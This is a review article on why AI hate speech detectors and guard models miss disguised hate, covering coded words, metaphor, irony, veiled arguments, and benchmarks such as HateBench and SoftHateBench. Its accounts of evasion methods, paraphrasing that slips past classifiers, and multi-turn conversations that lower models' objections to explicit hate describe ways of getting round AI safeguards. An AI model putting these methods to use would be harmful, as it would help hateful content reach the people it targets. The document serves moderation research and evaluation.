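Shen and colleagues describe two cases that show why it matters who runs the model. In the first, a user published a custom version of ChatGPT called "Hate" in OpenAI's store, and it wrote hateful text when asked for a Facebook post. OpenAI can remove products like that from its store. The second is GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. Bots running it published 15,000 posts in one day, about a tenth of all posts on the site that day.

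## How hostility moves from the words to the inference

A hateful post gets past a detector when it lacks the features the detector has learned to associate with hate, many of which are words. Disguising the post removes those words and leaves readers to infer the hostility.

### The words that move a score

Shen and colleagues masked words one at a time in 1,000 randomly chosen HateBench texts and weighted each change in score by the largest change that a substitute word could cause. They dropped words that appeared fewer than 20 times, then listed the 15 most influential words for Perspective, OpenAI Moderation and TweetHate.

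The word "gay" came first on all three lists. Group names take six of the 15 places for Perspective, six for TweetHate and about ten for Moderation. Most of the other words are put-downs such as "weak" and "disgusting". Some reliance on group names is reasonable, because hostility that targets no group isn't hate speech. But it causes problems when a name alone raises the score of a harmless post, or when a post can be hateful without naming the group.

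The lists probably exaggerate the role of group names. Every text in HateBench was generated in response to a request about a named group, so those names were bound to appear often enough to qualify, while a rare slur would be left out. Masking one word at a time also can't detect a meaning that comes from several ordinary words together.

Ye, Song and colleagues reported that swearing is another strong cue in *Profanity as a cue*, presented at a Japanese conference in March 2026. They tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 (a guard model) and four open general models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. In their first experiments, they altered sentences from HateCheck, an English test set for hate speech detectors.

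When Ye and colleagues masked the profanity in hateful sentences, every model caught fewer of them, and Perspective's recall fell furthest. Replacing the swear word with the generic label "profanity" lowered recall much less, so the models seem to react to swearing in general more than to particular words. Adding a swear word to harmless sentences caused many false alarms, especially in the larger models. Some of the masked sentences may no longer have been hateful, as the researchers acknowledge, so part of the fall in recall may not be error.

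Their results on REACT, a multilingual collection, avoid that problem because the texts are unaltered. The table shows the share of texts each detector labelled correctly when the general models received no examples.

| Detector | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, no profanity | Harmless, with profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 13% | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 81% | 98% | 92% |
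| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 80% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 90% | 97% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 96% | 97% | 83% |

All five detectors missed far more hate when it contained no profanity. Ambiguity doesn't explain this, since pairs of human annotators agreed on an average of 92% of those texts. Language explains some of Perspective's low scores, because Perspective caught almost nothing in the Afrikaans texts, with or without profanity. But the gap is even wider without the Afrikaans set. Across the other four sets, Perspective caught an average of 14% of hateful texts without profanity and 74% of those with it.

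Llama Guard 3 was the most robust model on altered versions of HateCheck, but on REACT it did no better than Llama 3.1 on hate without profanity and flagged more harmless swearing. Showing a model some examples first improved its detection of hate without profanity but sometimes made it flag more harmless swearing. With examples, Qwen 3 8B rose from 64% to 85% on hateful texts without profanity but fell from 88% to 72% on harmless texts with it.

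### A detector made of word weights

A detector's score can fall while the meaning of the text stays the same. Suppose a simple detector looks for complaints about restaurants. It starts from −2.5 and adds a weight for each word on its list: 2.6 for "disgusting", 1.4 for "terribly", 1.0 for "slow", 0.3 for "service" and 0.2 for "soup". Other words add nothing. It then converts the total, t, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t), and flags any text that scores above 0.5.

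| Text | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was disgusting and the service terribly slow. | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| The same sentence with "disgusting" masked | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Our dog declined the soup, and I finished a novel before the service reached us. | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| It's disgusting how good the soup is, and I was terribly sad to finish it. | 1.7 | 0.85 |

Any reader understands the complaint in the sentence about the dog and the novel, but its words add almost nothing to the detector's score. Masking any single word changes the score by less than 0.03, even though the complaint about the soup depends entirely on "declined". Yet the detector flags a compliment because the customer used strong words.

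Real detectors do better than this because encoder classifiers and language models read each word in context, and can learn that "disgusting how good" is praise. But a detector learns whatever separates the hateful and harmless texts in its training data. If insults are enough to separate most of them, it learns little about how to classify the rest.

### Spelling, substitutes and coded names

Altered spelling is the disguise that requires the least inference. The reader only has to recognise a word despite a changed letter or an extra space. The detector has to restore the usual spelling, and can then treat the word as it would the original.

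A substituted term such as "unalive" is harder for both the reader and the detector, because the reader has to know or guess what it stands for and the detector needs an up-to-date vocabulary. When the substitute is an ordinary word such as "mascara", the detector also has to tell from the context whether someone is using it in the coded sense, since most people who write the word mean the cosmetic.

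A coded group name hides the target but can leave the hostility visible. A rude post about "the lamplighters" still sounds rude, but it appears to be about a trade unless the reader knows that the forum uses the name for the Velmari. A detector needs the same knowledge. Without it, the detector won't find the kind of word that most influenced all three detectors in HateBench.

Many other codes exist. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) classifies "indirect linguistic encoding", which is wording that hides a sensitive meaning but lets a human recover it. The taxonomy has 11 classes, which divide into 33 narrower mechanisms. The examples below are harmless, and the last column counts the posts in which annotators found each class, out of 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky.

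| Class | What the reader does | Harmless example | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Sees through altered characters | "s0up" | 151 |
| Phonetic substitution | Says it aloud | "soop" | 331 |
| Formal compression | Expands a short form | "BYO" for "bring your own" | 240 |
| Formal encoding systems | Applies a fixed rule | "puos", read backwards | 63 |
| Conventional sign reassignment | Recalls an agreed meaning | "86" in American kitchens, for a dish that has run out | 128 |
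| Morpho-lexical encoding | Takes a built word apart | "brunch" | 56 |
| Referential alias encoding | Identifies someone or something by a nickname | "the Big Apple" | 29 |
| Semantic circumlocution | Works out what a vague or softer phrase refers to | "passed away" | 135 |
| Metaphorical and metonymic encoding | Follows a likeness or association | "dishwater" for weak soup | 45 |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Interprets a picture | A bowl emoji for soup | 72 |
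| Cross-linguistic transformation | Translates, or reads another script | "Suppe" | 10 |

The researchers alternated between existing theory and real posts for four rounds, until a fresh sample of 300 posts required no new class. Two annotators then labelled the 2,000 posts and agreed well on the classes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.789 (on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa). The counts don't show how common each class is online, because the researchers deliberately included many posts with known coded terms.

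Firoozfar and colleagues sorted codes by how a reader recovers the meaning, ignoring the writer's purpose and the topic. This makes sense for moderation because harmless and hostile users share the same methods, so a category such as "evasion by hateful users" would require a moderator to know the writer's motive before recognising the code. Individual codes also fall out of use once outsiders learn them, but the methods of making them recur. Of the 1,737 coded expressions in the posts, 257 combined two or more classes, for instance by using numbers for the letters of an abbreviation. A taxonomy based on methods can describe such combinations without new categories.

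Language models recognised more coded posts when Firoozfar and colleagues gave them the taxonomy, but the researchers leave separate models or human reviewers to judge the target and intent.

### Metaphor

Metaphor, one of the 11 classes, gives readers more than the meaning of a hidden word. It describes one thing, the target domain, in terms of another, the source domain, and readers apply some of what they know about the source to the target. Suppose a newspaper reports that Velmari families are "pouring into" a town. The families correspond to water, the town to a container and their arrival to a flow. People know that containers overflow and that barriers hold water back, so a reader may start to think about barriers even though the report never mentioned one.

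*When People are Floods* (Mendelsohn and Budak, 2025) studies metaphors from seven source domains in American tweets about immigration: animals, vermin, parasites, physical pressure, water, commodities and war. It points out that each domain suggests a different threat and remedy. Water and pressure metaphors present the country as a container that needs stronger walls, whereas vermin and parasite metaphors make extermination seem a plausible response. To recognise the hostility, a detector would have to identify the words as metaphorical in context and infer what the comparison implies people should do.

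A metaphor's source domain doesn't by itself determine whether the metaphor is hostile. *Not all ANIMALs are equal* (Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann, 2026) compares immigration described as a flood with immigration described as a tide that lifts all boats. Both descriptions use water, but "flood" suggests something filling up and doing damage, while "tide" can suggest a natural event that benefits everyone. A detector that treated all water words as hostile would also flag the welcoming description.

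Otmakhova and colleagues call the kind of situation a word brings to mind its semantic frame. They found that conservatives writing about immigration tended to choose frames that suggest a loss of control, while liberals chose neutral frames or ones that present immigrants as victims. Often, both groups' metaphors came from the same source domain.

The general models in their tests were not good at naming source domains. Given a list of 99, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 each chose the right one 53% of the time without training for the task, compared with 84% for a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Several labels on the list are also close in meaning, so a model can understand a metaphor and still pick the wrong label.

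People disagree about metaphors as well. Two researchers testing Mendelsohn and Budak's guidelines on 80 tweets reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67. Members of the public labelled 1,600 tweets, with about eight people per tweet, and reached only 0.32. Mendelsohn and Budak expected this because how people understand a metaphor depends on how they think. They therefore scored each tweet by the share of people who saw a metaphor in it. A detector trained on yes-or-no labels would lose that information.

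It is also unclear how much metaphors change minds. In some experiments Mendelsohn and Budak review, comparing immigrants to animals increased support for restricting immigration. In others, blatant metaphors put readers off, apparently because they noticed the metaphors and examined the message more closely. A common phrase such as "a wave of arrivals" may therefore influence some readers more than an openly insulting comparison, and it is also harder for a moderator to object to.

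### Irony and disclaimers

The taxonomy has no class for irony. A reader can understand every word of "How lovely, another Velmari bakery" and still not know whether the writer is pleased. To read it as hostile, the reader has to decide that the writer can't mean it and reverse the meaning. The evidence of irony usually lies outside the sentence, in the writer's earlier posts or in the thread the remark answers, so a detector that receives only the sentence has just the literal compliment to classify.

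A disclaimer works differently, because the writer states a friendly attitude outright. Someone who begins "I have nothing against the Velmari" may go on to complain about them for three paragraphs, so the reader has to weigh the denial against the rest. A detector has to do the same. It will miss the complaint if it simply accepts the denial, and it will flag sincere writers if it treats every denial as a warning sign.

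*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tests how well moderation models recognise soft hate. It includes versions that combine disclaimers with an unnamed target, and detectors on average caught fewer of these than of any other kind.

### Argument

In soft hate, the writer may not express any attitude to the group. Su and colleagues explain this using the Argumentum Model of Topics, a theory of argument that separates what a speaker says from what the audience has to add. "Topics" here means standard patterns of reasoning, an old sense of the word from rhetoric. The courteous letter about school places can illustrate the model's six parts.

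| Part | Role | In the letter | Stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoxon | A value or belief that the audience shares | A town should look after its own pupils. | Yes |
| Datum | A claimed fact | Velmari families enrolled their children, and now the school has a waiting list. | Yes |
| Premise | What the shared value and the claimed fact imply together | The Velmari are taking places from the town's own pupils. | No |
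| Locus | The type of relation behind the reasoning | From a harm to its remedy | No |
| Maxim | A general rule based on that relation | If newcomers cause harm, keep them out. | No |
| Standpoint | The conclusion | The town should stop Velmari families from settling. | No |

The reader combines the shared value with the claimed fact to reach the premise, then applies the maxim to the premise to reach the conclusion. Both steps are defeasible, meaning they seem reasonable but new information can overturn them. For example, the reader might learn that the waiting list is older than the first Velmari enrolment.

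Detection is difficult because someone with no hostility could write much the same thing. A head teacher might mention the new families and the waiting list to ask for another classroom. Readers of that letter would supply a different premise, that the school is too small, and a different maxim, that a town should expand a service when it runs out of room. A detector therefore has to estimate which missing steps readers are likely to supply, and it can't do this from the facts in the letter alone.

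The wording can still hint at the hostility, since "its own pupils" excludes the Velmari children even though they go to the same school. If the writer had said "all its pupils", the same facts would lead much more naturally to the extra classroom. None of these words is hostile, and a detector that weighs words separately would barely distinguish the two versions.

According to the argumentation scholar Palmieri, a critic can challenge the datum, the endoxon or the maxim in an argument of this kind. Here the critic could ask whether the waiting list really followed the enrolments, whether the town's duty covers Velmari children, and whether a shortage of places justifies keeping anyone out. A fact-checker would address only the claim about the waiting list, which may be true. The hostility depends on the assumptions about whom the town should look after and what it may do to newcomers.

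Su and colleagues also suggest why such arguments might persuade. Drawing on Relevance Theory, they say an argument is compelling when it offers the audience a lot for little mental effort. An appeal to children's schooling feels important, and a conclusion that fits a familiar stereotype is easy to reach. Their explanation remains a hypothesis, because they estimated both qualities with language models and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

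Researchers define soft hate differently. According to *Zooming in on the study of soft hate speech* (Serafis and Assimakopoulos, 2024), scholars introduced the term to cover every implicit, covert or indirect form of hate, as opposed to speech that meets the legal threshold. Su and colleagues reserve it for arguments, and count irony, euphemism and coded language as "hard" hate when they break a law or a platform's rules. An ironic post could therefore be soft hate in one study and hard hate in another, which makes their results difficult to compare.

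Readers can easily supply the missing steps when they have met them many times before. *The institutionalization of hatred politics in the Mediterranean* (Serafis, Zappettini and Assimakopoulos, 2023) examined how mainstream centre-left and centre-right news sites covered the European refugee crisis. Arguments for preventing migration relied on danger, numbers and the burden that migrants supposedly represent. "Burden" is among the 15 most influential words for both Perspective and TweetHate in HateBench, but a writer can imply a burden without using the word, by describing a crowded school. A detector that flagged every report of newcomers and crowded schools would also flag a lot of ordinary local news.

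## How well current detectors find disguised hate

The most detailed measurements come from SoftHateBench, in which Su and colleagues tested 12 detectors on the same hostile positions worded in four ways. They started with 4,745 openly hateful posts aimed at 28 groups, drawn from six public collections. A pipeline built around the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 then wrote three softer versions of each post. Annotators checked the first of these versions before the researchers accepted it.

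| Version | What changes | Example, for a post demanding that the Velmari leave town |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | The demand itself, with insults |
| Plain argument | A shared value and a claimed fact replace the demand | A comment that towns should look after their pupils, and that the waiting list followed the Velmari enrolments |
| Coded group name | The argument stays, but an indirect reference replaces the group's name | The same comment about "the families from across the river" |
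| Veiled hostility | A chatty post with a disclaimer and no group name | A resident with nothing against anyone wonders why the waiting list appeared when it did |

Average recall over the 12 detectors fell from 76.8% on the originals to 43.5% on plain arguments, 32.9% on coded group names and 21.2% on veiled hostility.

| Detector | Original | Plain argument | Coded group name | Veiled hostility |
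|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Encoder classifiers** | | | | |
| HateBERT (IMSyPP) | 77.9% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 17.0% |
| HateBERT (GroNLP) | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HateRoBERTa | 68.9% | 12.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| **General models** | | | | |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0% | 35.7% | 18.4% | 24.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
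| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8% | 64.6% | 40.8% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| **Guard models** | | | | |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |

Encoder classifiers did worst. HateRoBERTa lost most of its recall when an argument replaced the insults, even though the text still named the group. One of the two HateBERT versions caught only a quarter of the posts even before they were disguised, which lowers the averages.

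The six general models worked as LLM moderators, all with the same written instruction to flag slurs, threats, and calls to exclude a group or remove its rights. The policy therefore covered the conclusions that the veiled posts lead to. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, still missed half of these posts. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had written the posts, missed three quarters of them.

GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before it answers, did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 4B on all four versions. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that general reasoning is not enough to recognise soft hate. Gemma may also simply flag more text, hateful or not, and a test of recall can't rule this out.

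Llama Guard 3 caught only about 28 of the 4,745 veiled posts. The guard models in this test were all small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and larger versions may do better.

Qwen3Guard is the only exception to the decline. It caught more of the texts with coded group names than of the original posts, and far more than when the same arguments named the group. The researchers conclude that it is more sensitive to coded references. That could be a strength, but the model may also flag any indirect reference to people, such as when a local reporter writes "the families from across the river" to avoid singling anyone out.

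Recall also varied with the target and was lowest for hostility over politics and social class, which often reads like an ordinary policy proposal. GPT-5 mini caught 84.7% of the plain arguments against gay and lesbian people, 64.4% of those against the working class and 20.0% of those against elites. The figure for elites seems to rest on only about 30 texts. Many hate speech policies don't protect elites at all, so a platform might not want its detector to flag hostility toward them.

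### The missing harmless texts

SoftHateBench's main scores leave out harmless texts, so a detector that flagged every post would score 100%, a limitation Su and colleagues acknowledge. This makes the ranking of detectors unreliable, because a model can reach the top by flagging any post about a minority.

An appendix partly fills the gap for three of the models. The researchers had DeepSeek turn 500 of the hostile conclusions into friendly ones and produced matching texts that argue, for instance, for welcoming a group instead of restricting it. They then compared accuracy on a mix of hateful and harmless texts with accuracy on two older collections: HateCheck (short test sentences) and Latent Hatred (implicit hate from Twitter).

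| Model | Accuracy, HateCheck | Accuracy, Latent Hatred | Accuracy, SoftHateBench with harmless texts | Recall on the last set (calculated) | False-positive rate on the last set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 95.1% | 81.1% | 72.6% | about 50% | about 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.6% | 76.3% | 62.3% | about 25% | about 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.8% | 76.6% | 55.1% | about 11% | about 0.5% |

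The paper doesn't report the last two columns, which are calculated from its accuracy and F1 scores on the assumption that half of the texts were hateful. The same scores would also fit models that flag nearly all the hateful texts and many of the harmless ones, but such models would need a recall of at least 95%, and none of the three came close to that on any soft version. The calculated recall almost exactly matches each model's result on veiled hostility, which suggests that the hateful half came from that version.

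These three models therefore seem to miss hate much more often than they flag friendly texts, which they rarely do. GPT-OSS-20B did little better than a detector that calls everything harmless, which would score 50%.

The harmless texts were probably easy to classify, though, because they argued for welcoming the Velmari while the hateful ones argued for keeping them out. The head teacher's letter asking for another classroom would be much harder, since it would share most of its sentences with a hateful text. GPT-5 mini's false-positive rate of 5% on friendly texts gives little idea of how often it would flag that letter. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the other nine detectors, including Gemma and Qwen3Guard.

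### Why these results look worse than HateBench's

HateBench ran a small test of a plain request to avoid detection, and eight detectors together caught 77% of the hateful texts. Detectors caught an average of 21.2% of SoftHateBench's veiled posts. Most of that gap probably comes from how the researchers made and chose the texts.

HateBench's sample was random, so it included clumsy attempts as well as good ones. Su and colleagues kept only the texts that best met their criteria for a coherent argument, up to 300 for each group, and their pipeline also excluded candidates that two other hate speech classifiers flagged. Neither of those classifiers is among the 12 in the main test, but detectors trained on similar data tend to react to similar words, so a text that evades two of them is more likely than usual to evade a third.

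The researchers filtered the original posts in the opposite direction. To make sure these were hateful, they ran 11 detectors on 35,084 candidates and kept the 16,426 that more than seven flagged. Six of those detectors are also in the main test, so they were scored on posts selected partly using their own results. This makes recall on the originals higher than it would be on a random sample of hate speech. The average fall of 55.7 points from the originals to the veiled posts therefore compares posts that detectors catch easily with posts that they tend to miss. The fall is not in doubt, but it would be smaller for ordinary posts.

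The two studies also tested different detectors. SoftHateBench includes neither Perspective nor OpenAI's Moderation service, and HateBench's test had no guard models or LLM moderators. The closest match is between LFTW, which caught 17 of the 22 hateful texts in HateBench's test, and HateRoBERTa, which caught 3.3% of SoftHateBench's veiled posts. Both classifiers come from the same 2021 project and may be the same model. A weaker set of detectors can't explain a difference that large, so the texts must account for much of it.

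Becker and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label the original HateBench texts, which are machine-written and mostly crude, and it found 91.8% of the hateful ones. It found almost the same share, 91.6%, of the openly hateful, human-written posts in SoftHateBench. The model seems to recognise open hostility equally well whether a person or a machine wrote it, and its recall drops to about half only when the hostility is veiled. The two research teams gave it different instructions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 42 points.

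GPT-5 mini's false alarms show the reverse pattern. It labelled 748 of HateBench's 4,197 harmless texts (18%) as hateful, compared with about 5% of the friendly texts in SoftHateBench. Many of HateBench's harmless texts contain swearing, so even a fairly recent general model may give rude words too much weight and polite ones too little.

SoftHateBench's texts also took far more effort to make than a single request. When Su and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.1 directly for hateful text, it refused 89% of the time. It refused 44% of requests to rewrite an openly hateful post in a softer form. They did not run the detectors on the softer rewrites, which would have been the closest match to what an ordinary user gets from a single request. Those rewrites would probably be easier to detect than SoftHateBench's texts and harder to detect than HateBench's.

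Detectors may also be right to pass some of the veiled posts counted as misses. When annotators checked a sample, most of them agreed that a post was valid soft hate in only 64% of cases.

### Metaphor, alone and in conversation

General models from 2024 had similar trouble with metaphor. In *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave five of them a written safety policy and asked whether each text broke it. The texts were 150 examples each of explicit, implicit and metaphorical hate. Every model caught more than 71% of the explicit texts. The best model on the metaphorical texts, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, caught 54.6%.

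Specialised detectors followed the same pattern. The 27-billion-parameter version of the guard model ShieldGemma did worse overall than the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions. A bigger guard model therefore cannot be relied on to fix the poor results that SoftHateBench reported for small ones.

This test had no harmless texts either, and its labels are open to question. The annotators who approved the metaphors saw each one next to the hateful sentence it came from, and they knew what the study was about. Some of the published examples read as praise for the group they are supposed to attack. A moderator who saw only the metaphor would have little reason to remove it, so the low score may partly reflect texts that no longer read as hateful without the original.

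In a second test, Zeng and colleagues put explicit hate into 50 short conversations. Each began with a neutral line, followed by three metaphorical remarks and one explicitly hateful one. They moved the explicit remark to different positions and also tried it on its own. Human judges recorded whether the model refused to continue or warned about the content.

| Model | Explicit remark alone | After the opening line | After one metaphorical remark | After two | After three |
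|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 89% | 81% | 45% | 43% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 82% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 96% | 92% | 79% | 68% | 77% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90% | 68% | 65% | 38% | 32% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 75% | 72% | 42% | 40% |

GPT-4o objected to 95% of the explicit remarks when they appeared alone and 43% when they followed three metaphorical remarks. With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 85% to 98% and 30% to 57%, so chance can't explain the drop. The small recovery of Gemini and Claude in the last column could easily be chance.

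Zeng and colleagues attribute the decline to the metaphors. They did not test conversations in which three harmless remarks came before the explicit one, so they can't separate the effect of metaphor from that of a longer conversation. Their results suggest that context of any kind matters, since a single neutral opening line lowered Llama's rate from 90% to 68%.

The percentages also don't measure moderation, because the models were taking part in the conversation as chat assistants and nobody had asked them to check it against a policy. An assistant may let a remark pass to keep a conversation going and still label it hateful if asked. The result is mainly a warning for platforms that give a detector the whole thread along with a post. The thread can reveal irony that isn't clear from the post alone, but earlier friendly-sounding messages might also make an openly hateful post look milder.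 All five models are now well out of date, so the test would need repeating before anyone applied its numbers to current models.

### Newer models

Research on implicit hate has lagged behind the models. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate. GPT-5 mini, the general model that did best on veiled hostility in SoftHateBench, was small and cheap even when it was new. The leading models of late 2026 are much more capable and may well catch more. Su and colleagues have published their dataset, so a company choosing a detector can run a current model on it and add harmless texts of its own.

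The most recent results for large models concern altered characters in Chinese, a disguise that takes readers much less effort to understand than an argument does. In an earlier study, *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced some of the words with sound-alike characters or emoji. GPT-4o's F1, averaged over both classes, fell from 0.796 to 0.638 with the sound-alikes and to 0.660 with the emoji. Because sound-alike characters keep the pronunciation, the researchers also gave the models the sentences in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. Adding pinyin to the text made little difference to GPT-4o, whose score rose slightly with English instructions and fell slightly with Chinese ones.

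Two years later, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benchmark has 980 Chinese texts. The researchers altered how characters look and kept only alterations that a person could reverse by eye. Two annotators who saw the altered characters without context identified the original 99% of the time. The researchers compared each model's verdict on an altered text with its verdict on the same text in normal writing.

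Altering the characters raised the share of harmful texts that the models missed by 6.1 percentage points, and by 12.5 points when the researchers altered as much of the text as they could. It also raised the false-positive rate by 4.7 points, so people who write unusually for harmless reasons would have posts removed too. Warning the models to expect altered characters added only 1 to 1.5 points to the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct after the alteration.

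These losses look modest beside those in SoftHateBench, where GPT-5 mini's recall fell by 21 points when an argument replaced open abuse, even though every word was spelled normally and the group was still named. The comparison is rough because the languages, models and texts differ, but it fits the idea that detectors are better at catching disguised words than unstated hostile conclusions.

SinoGlyphBench is difficult partly for reasons unrelated to disguise. Even on unaltered text, the models chose the correct label only about 65% of the time. The four labels were hostility toward groups, personal abuse, harmless text and cases that depend on context. People also struggled to apply them, and agreement between two annotators was only 0.333 (kappa) before they resolved their differences.

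### Languages other than English

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) presents a dataset of 10,000 Persian tweets from 2013 to 2022, with separate labels for explicit and implicit hate. Three native speakers labeled the tweets and found 31% hateful. Half of the tweets were chosen at random and half to cover every level of a classifier's score. The best existing models for Persian hate speech reached an F1 of 79%, but that score covers explicit and implicit hate together. The models did much worse at identifying whom a tweet attacked, with an average F1 of 25.5% across target categories.

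ParsHate's annotators agreed less about implicit hate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.51) than about whether a tweet was hateful at all (0.69). They disagreed most about cultural and historical references, the most common device in the implicit tweets, mainly because some recognised an allusion that others did not know. A model trained on less Persian than English is likely to miss such allusions more often. ParsHate also counts hostility toward politicians and occupations as hate, so a model using a narrower definition would get some of its labels wrong.

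*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 general models on short sentences in eight languages and varieties used in Southeast Asia, including harmless sentences that resemble hate speech. For Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, three native speakers all had to agree on each label, which leaves out cases on which people differ. The sentences in the other four come from SGHateCheck, an earlier test with a less strict rule. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for models without extra training.

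| | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Malay | Mandarin | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI), the best in every column | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.0 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| Weakest of the 12 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 57.1 | 72.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 54.9 |

The model matters more here than the language. Scores for OpenAI's o3 varied by about 9 points across the eight columns, while the gap between the best and weakest models in Tagalog was almost 29 points. A platform that picks a small open model because it works tolerably in Vietnamese could get much worse results in Tagalog or Tamil.

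These scores combine every kind of sentence in the test, and most of the hateful ones are explicit. The models handled threats and slurs well but were uneven on implied insults, particularly those that relied on a local idiom. They did worst on counterspeech, in which someone quotes a hateful phrase to condemn it. Heavy reliance on wording would explain both kinds of error, since an idiom can insult without a hostile word and counterspeech repeats hostile words.

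Ng and colleagues also trained the open models on existing collections of hate speech in these languages. This raised Gemma's F1 from 74.5 to 86.2 in Singlish but lowered it from 77.0 to 65.0 in Mandarin. The researchers suspect that the Mandarin training data lacked the altered spellings in the test.

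## How much disguise a message can bear before readers lose it

The more heavily someone disguises a hateful post, the fewer readers are likely to understand it. An evasion rate doesn't measure that loss, so anyone who relies on one also needs to know how much of the meaning readers could still understand.

### The readers' curve and the detector's curve

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, built a small mathematical model of this trade-off. They start from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation as joint work, in which people use shared knowledge to understand each other. Each altered word makes readers work harder. They treat the detector as a bystander from whom the writer hopes to hide the meaning.

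The model gives the share of readers who understand a text as

U(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(α(d − β)))

Here d is the amount of disguise, such as the number of altered words. β is the amount at which half the readers still understand, and α sets how steeply understanding falls around that point. If α is 2 and β is 3, then 98% of readers understand a text with one altered word, 50% with three and 2% with five. Readers who share more background have a higher β. For example, 88% of a forum's members still understand the text with five altered words if their β is 6.

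As the disguise gets heavier, the chance that a detector flags the text falls along a curve of the same shape as the one for readers' understanding, but with its own midpoint and slope. The disguise works only if the detector stops flagging the text before most readers stop understanding it. Fillies and colleagues use the term "Majority Understandable Modulation" for the point where most readers lose the meaning, although one of their figures uses it for the point where most models stop detecting the text.

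To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 false claims about COVID-19 and altered one to five important words in each, using seven kinds of algospeak, to produce 700 texts. Seven language models then judged whether each text was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words.

Code words were one of the seven kinds of disguise. GPT-4o mini missed half the statements at about 2.7 code words, but it failed at half the reconstructions at only about 0.85. The figures below are calculated from the two fitted curves. The last column multiplies the share missed by the share reconstructed, which assumes the two are independent.

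| Code words in the statement | Flagged as misinformation | Reconstructed correctly | Missed by the detector and still understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 99% | 2% |
| 1 | 93% | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 39% | almost none | almost none |

On these curves, adding code words doesn't help the writer, because the meaning is lost before the detector fails. The exact numbers are uncertain. The paper's text reports 40% correct reconstructions at one code word, but the curve shows 30%, and an appendix puts the detection midpoint at 3.70 instead of 2.71 without explaining the difference. The order of the two midpoints is more reliable because it was the same for all seven models. In the appendix, the models failed at half the reconstructions after 0.5 to 1.2 code words and missed half the statements after 1.7 to 3.7.

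By contrast, GPT-4o mini still flagged over 80% of statements with five respelled words, and it could restore most of the words. For some other methods, detection fell but the words could still be reconstructed fairly well, so the trade-off doesn't protect moderators from every kind of disguise. Fillies and colleagues suggest that moderators benefit from pushing hostile users from loose rewording toward fixed codes, which those users must invent and teach to their audience.

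The experiment used language models instead of human readers, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the model on hate speech. Restoring the exact word is also a stricter test than understanding the message, since readers can notice hostility without knowing whom a code word stands for.

Single sentences also lack the context that a conversation gives readers. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) describes chats on the gaming platform in which earlier messages let readers work out what a substituted word meant. The 0.85 is therefore weak evidence of how many code words a person could understand in a real thread.

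### Paraphrases that lost the hate

HateBench tests hate speech itself, with human judges. Shen and colleagues took 120 machine-written hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI Moderation and TweetHate had all flagged, and used a small open model, BLOOMZ-3B, to paraphrase them. The detectors missed between 82.4% and 93.9% of the paraphrases.

Three of the researchers then compared a sample of paraphrases with the originals. They counted a paraphrase as equally hateful if it was still hateful and targeted the same group. Most of the sampled paraphrases failed this check.

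| Detector | Evasion rate | Equally hateful, in the sample | Both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 82.4% | 34.8% | 29% |
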